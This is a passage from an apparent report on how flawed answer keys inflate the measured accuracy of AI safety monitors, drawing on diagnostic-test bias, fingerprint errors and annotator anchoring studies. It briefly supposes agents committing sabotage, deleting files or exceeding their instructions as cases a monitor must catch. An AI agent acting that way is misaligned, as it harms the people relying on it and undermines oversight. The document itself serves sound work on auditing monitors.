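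Diagnostic review bias arises when the reference standard is a separate test, but the person reading it knows the result of the test under study. A 1975 study compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, for finding blood clots in the leg. The report gave no sign that whoever read the venograms was unaware of the ultrasound results. A doctor who knew that the ultrasound suggested a clot might have searched the venogram harder for one.

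A team can prevent diagnostic review bias by hiding the monitor's verdict from the person who labels the transcript. Incorporation bias is harder to remove because the team may need a different answer key. If a company's rules let reviewers stop an agent partly because the monitor gave it a high score, the monitor's scores have already influenced the record of stopped agents. Hiding the scores from a later auditor would not remove that influence.

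Researchers studying American police used one test on both sides of the comparison. Officers trained as drug recognition experts examine drivers and judge whether drugs have impaired them, and prosecutors use these opinions in court. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, examined the research that supporters cite for the accuracy of these opinions. The reasoning in that research starts with a driver who fails a roadside sobriety test, which the officer takes as proof of impairment. A breath test then rules out alcohol as the cause, and the officer predicts which type of drug is responsible. If a laboratory finds that drug, the result supposedly confirms that the driver was impaired.

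But a laboratory test can only show that the driver had taken a drug, and traces can remain for hours or days after its effects have worn off. Apart from the sobriety test, none of the three studies measured driving or physical or mental impairment. The sobriety test was part of the procedure under study and also the only evidence that the procedure had reached the right answer. The studies did not report how often sober people fail it.

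One study reported that when officers trained as drug recognition experts said drugs were present, laboratories found drugs 94% of the time. Other officers had already arrested the study's 173 drivers and screened them for signs of drug use. The experts said that all 173 had taken drugs, and blood tests found drugs in 162. As Kane points out, officers who picked drivers from this group by tossing a coin would also have been right about 94% of the time. Another study counted an officer's decision as supported if the laboratory confirmed one of the predicted drugs, even if the officer had wrongly named a second drug and missed a third. By that count officers were right in 83.5% of cases, but they predicted the full laboratory result in only 43%.

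No second reviewer checked Kane's assessments of the studies, though the arithmetic behind the 94% is easy to verify. An AI team could make the same mistake by using good evidence to answer the wrong question. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for sabotage and quotes the commands the agent ran. The system's logs can confirm that the agent ran them, but someone still has to decide whether doing so was sabotage. If that person relies on the monitor's explanation, the logs make the verdict seem better supported than it is, because they confirm only which commands the agent ran.

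### How much the flaws inflate accuracy

Researchers have tried to measure these effects by comparing flawed evaluations of medical tests with sounder ones. They usually express accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. In the 10,000-transcript example, the monitor flags 140 bad transcripts and misses 60, so the odds of flagging a bad one are 140/60, or 2.33. The odds of flagging an acceptable one are 294/9,506, or 0.031, which makes the diagnostic odds ratio about 75. A relative diagnostic odds ratio compares evaluations that have a flaw with evaluations of the same test that do not, and a value above 1 means that measured accuracy was higher in the flawed ones.

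Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) analysed 218 evaluations of medical tests in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 studies that were not in the first set. The table gives their relative diagnostic odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
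|---|---|---|
| Test was part of the reference standard | Not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Readers knew the other result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Patients had different reference standards | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |

The two figures in the middle row cover slightly different kinds of studies. The 1.3 is for studies in which someone interpreted the reference standard while knowing the test result, a problem called diagnostic review bias. The 1.1 is for any study without full blinding, including those in which the person reading the new test already knew the diagnosis.

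In the transcript example, very little copying would produce a relative odds ratio of 1.3. With blind reviewers, the audit gives a diagnostic odds ratio of about 24 and an apparent sensitivity of 45% for the monitor. If reviewers copied about one verdict in eighteen, the odds ratio would be 1.3 times as high and the apparent sensitivity would be 50%. A relative odds ratio of 1.9, the top of the interval, would correspond to copying about one verdict in seven and an apparent sensitivity of 57%. If reviewers copied half the time, the odds ratio would be almost ten times as high.

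This evidence is too weak to conclude that people who know a test result mostly ignore it. The comparison is between different studies, which also differ in their patients, their doctors and how they used the test. Only one of the 487 studies had none of the design flaws that Rutjes and colleagues looked for, and 216 did not report whether the readers were blind. Only 24 made the test part of the reference standard, so the interval for incorporation is wide, from 0.7 to 2.8. The data are compatible with incorporation nearly tripling the odds ratio or having no effect. Rutjes and colleagues' statistical model also allows a flaw's effect to vary between kinds of test, which partly explains why their intervals are wider despite the larger number of studies.

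Later research has not narrowed the estimates much. Morris, Selman and colleagues (2011), in *Methodological quality of test accuracy studies included in systematic reviews in obstetrics and gynaecology*, examined 300 studies and found no single design flaw with a clear effect on measured accuracy. Fewer than half of the studies reported whether the people reading the reference standard knew the test result. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2013) found consistent evidence that giving patients different reference standards affects results. It described the evidence on all sources outside its list of well-supported effects, including incorporation bias and diagnostic review bias, as limited.

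Differential verification is the best-supported flaw and the one a monitoring team could most easily overlook. It occurs when researchers use one reference standard for some patients and another for the rest, often depending on the test result. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Of these, 57 then had an X-ray of the lung arteries. The researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots because they showed no sign of one over the following year. With those 74 included, a normal scan correctly ruled out a clot 96% of the time, compared with 91% without them. An AI company does much the same if people read every flagged transcript but an automatic check clears the others. If that check overlooks the same things as the monitor, it will confirm the monitor's mistakes, even though using it looks better than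 leaving those transcripts unchecked, a flaw called partial verification bias.

These averages also come from many kinds of tests, including laboratory measurements that leave little room for interpretation. A reviewer deciding whether an agent's conduct was acceptable is much easier to sway. The medical figures are therefore a reason to expect some inflation, but a poor guide to how much reviewers of AI transcripts will defer to a monitor.

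### Whether an expert panel should see the test

When no single test can decide who has a disease, researchers often ask several experts to examine each patient's records and agree on a diagnosis. They must then choose whether to show the experts the result of the test under study. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that had used such panels. Only 53 reported whether the researchers had hidden any test results from the panel. In 23 of these, the researchers hid the result of the test under study, in 21 they showed the panel everything, and in most of the others they hid a different test. Reports of 67 of the 81 studies left out important information about how the panel worked.

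The argument for showing the panel the test result is that experts make fewer wrong diagnoses when they have all the evidence. Crohn's disease, which inflames the bowel, is an example. A colonoscope, a camera on a flexible tube, can reach the colon and the last few centimetres of the small bowel, but doctors need scans to see most of the rest. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* (Taylor, Mallett and colleagues, 2014) sets out the plan for a trial comparing two of these scans, MRI and ultrasound. If the panel could not see either scan, it might record a diseased bowel as healthy, and a scan that had correctly found the disease would then count as a false alarm.

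The trial therefore gives the panel both scans, along with the patient's other results and six months of follow-up. A different radiologist first interprets each scan, under strict blinding. The panel also records how confident it was in each piece of evidence, so that the researchers can assess how far the scans influenced the diagnosis. *Streamline*, a pair of trials of whole-body MRI for lung and colorectal cancer, follows a similar plan. As *Streamlining staging of lung and colorectal cancer with whole body MRI* explains, the panel sees every scan, and the researchers document the findings from each so that they can estimate any incorporation bias. Researchers can use such records to detect this bias, but not to determine what the panel would have decided without the scan.

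Monitors can help reviewers in the same way, for example by pointing to the one line in a long transcript where an agent deleted a file. In the blind audit, reviewers missed 28 bad transcripts that the monitor had flagged. If they saw the flags, recognised all 28 and never copied a mistaken flag, the answer key would contain 110 mistakes instead of 138. But the flags would not help with the 12 bad transcripts that both the monitor and the reviewers missed. Reviewers would then recognise all 140 of the flagged bad transcripts but only 48 of the 60 unflagged ones. The key would be more complete for the bad transcripts the monitor caught, which tilts the audit in the monitor's favour even when reviewers use its evidence perfectly.

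Staged disclosure is meant to let the panel use the test result without biasing the measurement of the test's accuracy. The panel records a diagnosis without the test result, then sees the result and makes a second diagnosis. Researchers can measure the test's accuracy against the first diagnosis, and compare the two diagnoses to see how much the test changed the experts' minds. Bertens and colleagues found this design in only two of the 81 studies they reviewed.

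Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, tried a staged procedure with three experts and 11 patients who might have had a disease such as Alzheimer's. Each expert first gave a diagnosis from the records of the patient's early visits, including a brain scan. The system then locked that answer, and the expert gave a second diagnosis after seeing how the patient had fared over the next two years. Handels and colleagues kept biomarkers, such as proteins in the spinal fluid, out of both stages because researchers might later want to test them against the panel's diagnosis. They left the early records in because experts can't judge whether a patient has declined without knowing the patient's initial condition.

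Locking the first answer protected it from later information, but the first answer still influenced the second. When Handels and colleagues asked the experts how much the early diagnosis had influenced the later one, their average answer was 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the experts met to discuss the cases they disagreed on, average agreement on the later diagnosis rose from 52% to 94%, but their confidence stayed at 85%. With 11 patients, this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that people can settle a disagreement without becoming more confident in the answer.

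In a staged procedure for AI review, the reviewer would label each transcript twice, once before seeing the monitor's evidence and once after. The first label should be used to audit the monitor, and the second is probably the better basis for deciding what to do about the agent. The Handels experiment suggests that the second label will partly reflect the first, so a team should not count the two as independent opinions.

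The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses who should sit on expert panels in its guidance on clinical studies of computer-assisted detection. This software marks suspicious areas on medical images. In a typical study, doctors interpret images with and without the software's marks, and researchers compare both sets of readings with a reference standard. The FDA recommends that the experts who set this standard not be among the doctors whose readings are compared with it.

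Suppose a radiologist overlooks a tumour while helping to set the reference standard for a study. Months later, she reads the same image for the study and finds the tumour because the software marked it. The study would count her correct reading as a false alarm, but if she missed the tumour again, it would count that as correct. A company would have the same problem if it used its reviewers' old rulings to test whether a monitor improves those reviewers' work. Having different people label the cases blind solves this problem.

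### Rechecking only the disagreements

An auditor may want experts to examine only the cases where the monitor and the reviewers disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. It became common in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The older method, growing the bacteria in a culture, missed many infections. When a sample was positive on the DNA test but negative in culture, researchers retested it by another method and often found that the DNA test had been right.

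The statistician Alula Hadgu objected in *The Lancet* in 1996 that this procedure is biased towards the new test. Rechecking the samples that only the new test called positive can raise its measured accuracy but never lower it, because the only possible correction is to reclassify an apparent false alarm as a success. Researchers can reduce this bias by also rechecking the samples that only the older method called positive, but they still don't recheck the samples on which the two methods agree, including those on which both are wrong.

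The blind audit of the 10,000 transcripts shows how much this matters when the recheck is perfect. The monitor and the reviewers disagree on 462 transcripts. An expert who never makes a mistake examines them all, restores the 28 bad transcripts that only the monitor had caught, and confirms the 48 that only the reviewers had caught. The expert also clears 95 acceptable transcripts that the reviewers had wrongly condemned. The corrected key lists 191 transcripts as bad, of which the monitor flagged 143:

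Sensitivity = 143 / 191 = 75%

This is much closer to the true value of 70% than the 45% that the audit gave before the recheck, but it is still too high. The main reason is that both the monitor and the reviewers missed 12 bad transcripts, which the expert never opened. Both also judged three acceptable transcripts to be bad.

Discrepant analysis does much worse when reviewers copy the monitor, because copying turns disagreements into shared mistakes. The next table compares blind reviewers with reviewers who adopt the monitor's verdict half the time.

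| | Blind reviewers | Half the verdicts copied |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts the expert rechecks | 462 | 231 |
| Sensitivity before the recheck | 45% | 79% |
| Sensitivity after the recheck | 75% | 92% |
| Precision after the recheck | 33% | 66% |
| Mistakes the expert never sees | 15 | 184 |

With copied verdicts, a perfect expert moves the estimated sensitivity further from the truth, from 79% to 92%. The expert's workload also halves, which a team could easily mistake for a sign that the monitor and reviewers are doing well.

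The expert can correct most of the shared mistakes in the copied audit with little extra reading. Of the 184 shared mistakes, 148 are acceptable transcripts that both the monitor and the reviewers condemned, and these are among only 274 transcripts that both marked as bad. If the expert also reads those 274, measured precision returns to its true value of 32% and measured sensitivity falls to 85%. The other 36 mistakes are bad transcripts that both passed, spread too thinly among about 9,500 for a random sample of a few hundred to measure reliably.

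Disagreement can still be a very good way to find errors in an answer key. Suppose researchers give an AI model long calculations in theoretical physics and compare its final answers with human solutions. They mark one answer wrong, but a physicist rechecks the calculation and finds that the model's answer was correct and the human solution contained the mistake.

Researchers in that position would have an advantage that most monitoring teams lack, because agreement between a person and a model on the result of a long calculation is strong evidence that both are right. A long calculation can go wrong in so many ways that unrelated mistakes almost never lead to the same wrong formula, although a shared faulty assumption can. When the only possible answers are "bad" and "acceptable", two unrelated mistakes on the same transcript always produce the same label, so agreement is weaker evidence.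 A physicist can also show that a formula is wrong by finding the faulty step. A dispute about whether an agent exceeded its instructions may have no such proof, so when a reviewer is persuaded by the monitor's argument, it may be unclear whether the reviewer has corrected a mistake or made one.

### Fingerprint examiners and their own earlier decisions

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. They may decide that the two come from the same finger, that they come from different fingers, or that the mark is too poor to tell. A second examiner then usually verifies a match. Researchers can directly measure how stable one examiner's decisions are by asking them to repeat an old comparison without telling them they have seen it before.

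Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. A colleague told the examiners that the prints were a pair the FBI had wrongly matched in a notorious case, and asked them to ignore that information when judging the prints. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original decision.

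Dror's study had only five examiners and no comparison group who received their old cases without a misleading story, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. A larger study from an FBI research programme, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), gives an idea of how often. It retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints each after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of those who changed their minds moved to "inconclusive". If each of Dror's five examiners had independently had an 11% chance of changing a match, the chance of at least four doing so would have been less than one in a thousand. This comparison is rough, because the interval was longer in Dror's study and the prints may have been harder, but ordinary inconsistency seems unlikely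 to explain the whole result.

The suggestion in Dror's experiment was also much stronger than a monitor's flag. The examiners heard that the FBI had already made a famous mistake with these prints, whereas a reviewer who sees a flag knows that many flags are wrong. The experiment shows that outside information can lead experts to reverse their own earlier judgements, but not how often a flag would do so.

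Ulery and colleagues' results are more directly relevant to stored decisions. The researchers knew which prints came from the same finger, so they could tell mistakes from changes of mind. Examiners repeated none of the four errors in which they had wrongly declared a match in the earlier test, but they repeated 30% of the errors in which they had wrongly ruled one out. In the same researchers' earlier study, examiners wrongly ruled out about 7.5% of the true matches, so someone who had made this error once was much more likely than average to make it again on the same pair. A second blind look by the same person can therefore catch many mistakes, but it is not independent of the first.

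A team that has kept its old rulings could run this test on its own reviewers by putting some cases back in the queue without showing the earlier ruling or the monitor's verdict. The team should expect some rulings to change. Fingerprint examiners' changes were concentrated on particular difficult pairs. Many AI review queues offer only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so a reviewer would have to choose one even on a case that a fingerprint examiner could call inconclusive. Many medical panels also have only two options. Of the 58 studies in which Bertens and colleagues could find the categories, 33 allowed only "disease present" or "disease absent".

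The notorious case that Dror's examiners heard about was the arrest of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. After bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. A computer search of the FBI's database listed 20 possible matches, and Mayfield was fourth. An FBI examiner said the print was his. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed, both knowing what the first had concluded. In April the Spanish police reported that they did not think the print matched, but the FBI stood by its decision and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed fingerprint expert also said the print was Mayfield's. The Spanish police then matched it to an Algerian man, and Mayfield went free after two weeks in custody.

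An international panel of experts that the FBI convened to review the error criticized the verification. The first examiner was a respected supervisor, and the panel concluded that colleagues who knew his decision did not expect to disagree with it and examined the print less thoroughly than they should have. In 2006, the US Justice Department's inspector general published a longer inquiry, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*. It found that examiners had used circular reasoning, treating unclear details in the Madrid print as matching features because they had already seen those features in Mayfield's. It also found that the two prints were unusually similar, which was partly why the database search had picked Mayfield out.

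The FBI laboratory afterwards introduced blind verification for some cases. It also began requiring examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, which is a form of staged disclosure.

Mayfield's case is the closest of these examples to a review queue. A computer searched more prints than any person could read and returned the ones that looked most alike, so the examiners received an unusually difficult comparison and a reason to believe the prints matched. Among acceptable transcripts, a monitor likewise sends reviewers the ones that look most like bad ones. Three more people confirmed the match, including the court's expert, who did not work for the FBI. But each knew that someone had already made the match, so their agreement added much less evidence than three blind opinions would have. Only the Spanish police, who had done their own comparison,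 gave the FBI a reason to doubt its answer, and the FBI at first tried to explain away their disagreement. One case cannot show how often verification fails like this, and investigators learned of the error only because another police force was working on the same print. Most reviewers' rulings on AI transcripts never get an independent second examination.

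## Experiments on annotators who see the machine's label first

Medical studies suggest that knowing a test's result inflates its measured accuracy, but the size of the effect is unclear, partly because the blind and unblind evaluations differed in other ways. Researchers who build labelled datasets can avoid this problem by choosing at random which annotators (people who label data) see a machine's label first, then comparing the resulting answer keys. Many teams already show annotators machine labels first to save time, a practice called pre-annotation.

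### Two answer keys for the same conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran such an experiment with 410 annotators recruited online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators decided which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", fitted each excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the experiment, and a label entered the answer key if at least three of them chose it.

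A control group saw only the excerpts. A second group also saw GPT-4's labels in a list headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. For a fourth group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's labels. Annotators who saw the labels were free to reject them.

The next table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose. The range covers the three ways of showing suggestions.

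| Annotators who had to choose a label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then used the keys to grade GPT-4. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The monitor in the 10,000-transcript example, with a precision of 32% and a recall of 70%, has an F1 of 0.44. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's answer key and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the gain came entirely from the change in the key. The F1 of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead.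 In the transcript example, reviewers who copied half the monitor's verdicts raised its apparent F1 by a similar amount, from 0.33 to 0.70.

The suggestions also changed how common some topics appeared to be in the conversations. The label "basing decisions on data" appeared on 4 excerpts in the control group's key and on 19 in the key from annotators who saw GPT-4's list. A company that counts how often its agents misbehave in a particular way could get a similarly distorted figure if its reviewers see the monitor's labels first.

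Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were no faster, taking 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for those who didn't. However, they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to simple check questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups, so the annotators who saw suggestions had not simply stopped reading.

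The control group's key was not necessarily better. Unaided annotators agreed with each other only weakly, and someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been real improvements. But a key that includes those improvements also includes any mistakes people accepted, and it can't be used to measure how good GPT-4 is. Schroeder and colleagues add that they hired crowd workers for a deliberately ambiguous task, and that experts might be less easily swayed.

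### More agreement without much more accuracy

Teams usually check labels by having several people label the same cases and measuring how often they agree. This works if people agree because they have read the same evidence, but people who have all seen the same suggested label can also agree by accepting it.

In the 10,000-transcript example, two blind reviewers have a kappa of 0.49. Kappa rises to 0.56 if each copies the monitor half the time, and to 0.79 if each copies it four times in five, but each reviewer's mistakes also increase, from 138 to 246 and then to 311. A team that chose the method with the highest kappa would therefore get the worst labels.

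Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, measured agreement and accuracy in the same experiment. Seventeen clinical research staff read notes on cancer patients, looked for side effects of immunotherapy and graded their severity. Each person did some notes alone and others with an AI's draft answers, in random order. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of labellers.

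| | Without AI draft | With AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on current severity, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current severity, second set | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Severity grades that were correct | 80% | 84% |
| Notes with every current grade correct | 19% | 26% |
| Median time per note | 7.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

The AI made the staff much faster and probably somewhat more accurate. The accuracy gain on individual severity grades was small enough to be due to chance, but the gain in fully correct notes was statistically significant. Agreement rose far more than accuracy, so much of the new agreement must have been on wrong answers. Gallifant and colleagues think the staff anchored on the drafts, but their experiment could not distinguish useful consistency from complacency.

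Eye specialists show the same jump in agreement. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior specialists to mark signs of diabetic eye disease on 51 photographs by hand. On average, two specialists both marked only 16% of the pixels that either had marked. Three annotators then corrected an AI's draft for 16 of the photographs, and this overlap rose to 71%. About 90% of the marks in the corrected versions came from the draft, and the annotators adjusted the outlines of only four of the 448 draft marks they kept. But only one specialist took part in both stages, and the two new annotators were less experienced, so the change of people may explain part of the gain.

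These annotators did not accept all of the AI's marks. The AI was poor at finding "cotton wool spots", a rare kind of pale patch, and at least one annotator removed 13 of the 14 it had drawn. Experts can evidently spot a draft that fails badly at one task. Their other corrections were less consistent. Only 9 of the 37 marks that someone deleted were deleted by more than one person, so a second reviewer would often have let the same mark stand.

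### Who corrects a wrong suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors to see who would catch them. Their 2,784 participants, also recruited online, checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions taken from company reports. Participants saw each table with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves and had an expert answer key. They scored each participant on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

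Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggested figure, while the others could reject it with one click. The extra work led the first group to accept more figures, both correct and incorrect. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

A review queue could unintentionally distort an audit in this way. If reviewers have to explain in writing why they dismiss a flag but can uphold one with a click, they will probably uphold more false alarms, and the monitor's measured precision will rise. If they have to fill in an incident report to uphold a flag, measured precision will probably fall.

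Among participants who had rated their views of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier, the less favourable half caught more of the planted errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of all participants had taken the survey, and researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Their advantage also depended on most of the test's suggestions being wrong. In the transcript example, only 60 of the monitor's 9,566 decisions not to flag are wrong, so a suspicious reviewer might do more harm than good there. Suspicion would help with the monitor's 434 flags, about two in three of which are wrong.

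Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may miss errors when they check AI systems. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, and participants who first saw three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than those who first saw three correct ones.

The kind of error mattered more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules well. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so these results may reflect the difficulty of the rules rather than deference to the AI. Either way, this kind of review removes most obvious slips from a monitor's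 answer key but leaves most errors of interpretation.

### Experts and tasks with firmer answers

Outlining the air-filled spaces in a skull on a CT scan takes expertise, but it is less subjective than labelling a conversation. In *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues (2026) first tested their AI by having two experts correct its outlines and comparing the outlines before and after. During revision of the paper, the two experts also outlined some of the scans from scratch, without seeing the AI's outlines or each other's. The scores below are Dice scores, which are F1 scores calculated over the points of an image.

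| | Experts corrected the AI's outline | Experts drew their own |
|---|---|---|
| AI against experts, space behind the ear | 0.95–0.97 | 0.81 |
| Expert against expert, same space | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| AI against experts, space behind the nose | 0.93–0.94 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Expert against expert, same space | 0.97 | 0.91 |

These differences are approximate because the blind comparisons included only eight and ten cases. Still, the AI looked almost perfect when scored against the corrected outlines, but not against the blind ones. Most differences between the AI's outlines and the experts' blind ones were within about 2 millimetres, and for the space behind the ear, the AI matched the experts about as well as they matched each other. Ionescu and colleagues treated the blind scores as the real test of accuracy and the scores against corrected outlines as a description of how the assisted workflow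 performs.

Pathologists who extracted facts from written reports seem to have been affected much less. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists labelled 893 cancer reports with an AI's draft on the screen, and 196 of the same reports without it. Kappa differed between the two versions by only 0.015 on average, and Chow and colleagues concluded that the draft did not systematically anchor the pathologists. The pathologists were co-authors of the study, and they may have remembered some answers from labelling the same reports twice. But the result is plausible, because a report usually states the size of a tumour or whether a lymph node contains cancer, and an expert can check the draft against the text in seconds.

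Similarly, in older work on grammar, annotators who corrected an accurate program's analysis of sentences were faster and more consistent than those who started from nothing, with no loss of quality (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, 2023). The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists four studies that found no automation bias, all of which used experts on tasks from their own field. Machine suggestions therefore seem to do least harm when an expert can look up the answer. Deciding whether an agent exceeded its instructions is often more like labelling a conversation than reading off a tumour's size.

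Machine labels can also help people find cases they would otherwise miss. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their writers, annotators labeled more than 10,000 texts, and an expert later re-examined cases where they and an AI model disagreed. For most labels in these cases, the annotators had been right more than 90% of the time when they applied the label, but they had often found only about half of the texts that deserved it. Because the expert re-examined only disagreements, annotators probably missed a smaller share overall. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, an expert who re-examined similar disagreements sided with the model against trained students in 39% to 59% of cases. A team that refuses all machine help may therefore leave many real failures out of its answer key. *WhoSaidIt* shows annotators the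 model's answer only after they have recorded their own, which keeps their first judgment independent and still helps them find cases they missed.

Labelling blind usually takes longer, though how much longer varies widely. Ionescu's experts spent over 80% less time correcting the AI's outlines than drawing their own. Two ophthalmologists in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* saved no measurable time with AI help. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelling emotions in text took about 50% longer without the model's answers, and their agreement was only slightly lower. The researchers therefore went back to showing the answers. With two people and 40 texts, they had little chance of detecting a moderate bias, and many teams probably rely on similarly small pilots to decide whether to show the model's answers.

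Hiding the monitor's verdicts only during an audit may also fail to remove their influence on reviewers. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports that suggestions biased annotators' labels in two fields. When the suggestions stopped, the bias faded in one field but persisted in the other. Reviewers who have worked with a monitor's flags for months could similarly remain biased toward its judgments in a blind audit.

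### When the rules change or allow two answers

Developers in the 2024 study *Who Validates the Validators?* revised their criteria as they graded, a problem known as criteria drift. Unaided people may therefore not have a settled idea of what they are looking for, although the comparisons so far between labels made with and without a machine's help have treated them as if they do.

Criteria drift can let the monitor influence even a blind audit. If reviewers develop their idea of misconduct mostly from transcripts the monitor has flagged, they will become precise about the kinds it catches and may have no settled view of the rest. Something similar happened with the CT scans, where Ionescu and colleagues say correcting the AI's drafts helped them clarify which region they wanted outlined. The experts' later blind outlines were independent of the AI's answer on each scan, but probably not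 of the definition the team had worked out while correcting its drafts.

Even fixed rules may allow more than one answer. Suppose the instructions forbid an agent to "make unnecessary changes", and it tidies other code while fixing a bug. A careful reviewer might find both "bad" and "acceptable" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single person can see both answers as correct.

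Most review forms make reviewers choose one answer, which hides whether they were sure of it. If half the reviewers call a transcript bad, half may be sure it is bad and half sure it isn't, or all of them may think it could go either way and pick at random. The labels look the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't tell from reviewers' choices how many people saw both answers as reasonable unless the form has an option for it, such as "maybe".

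This can lead a team to choose the wrong monitor. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts could reasonably be labeled either way. One monitor matches the team's labels on all 20 but gets 10 of the 80 clear cases wrong. Another gets all 80 clear cases right but gives the opposite label on the other 20. The first monitor agrees with the team on 90% of the transcripts and the second on 80%, even though only the first made clear mistakes.

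Guerdan and colleagues found this effect when they compared eight commercial AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They recommend asking people to select every answer they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen with these fuller ratings. On a task about toxic comments, the judge that ranked first on the fuller ratings ranked seventh of eight on forced choices.

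### How often annotators repeat their own labels

An answer key also contains some plain inconsistency. The FBI's research showed that fingerprint examiners changed about one decision in ten when they saw the same prints again. There is less direct evidence on annotators of text and images. The 2019 study of suggestions in expert fields put 50 texts that annotators had already labelled among 100 new ones. People who received suggestions repeated their own labels about as often as people who did not, so self-consistency did not reveal the bias that the study found by other means.

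Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues compared their specialists' new markings with ones the same people had made two years earlier. They estimate that the specialists differed from their own earlier work about as much as they differed from each other. But only the earlier markings had started from an AI's draft, so the comparison doesn't separate the specialists' inconsistency from the effect of the draft.

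Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues also infer that AI models seem to reproduce experts' markings better than other experts do. A simple AI model's markings overlapped with the earlier markings by 43%, whereas those of specialists working by hand overlapped with each other by only 16%. But the markings used to test the model had begun as a machine's draft, which would have helped it.

Even with blind labels, a monitor can agree with a reviewer more often than the reviewer agrees with themselves. Suppose a reviewer would call a borderline transcript bad four times out of five. If the reviewer labeled it twice, independently, the two labels would agree 68% of the time. A monitor that always called the transcript bad would agree with the reviewer 80% of the time. Its agreement is higher only because it always gives the reviewer's usual answer, and it would still be 80% if that answer were wrong.

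### One team's reading of the rules

Inconsistent labels at least show that something is unclear, and teams try to fix them with better guidelines. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, attributes some of its annotators' low agreement to guidelines that didn't say whether to label implied opinions as well as explicit ones. *Thomson* (2026), which describes how to build specialised AI models, recommends looking for such gaps before experts start labelling. It also describes a judge whose developers take its criteria from expert annotations and then validate it against expert annotations. If the experts all fill a gap in the guidelines in the same wrong way, their agreement will be high and the judge will learn their mistake.

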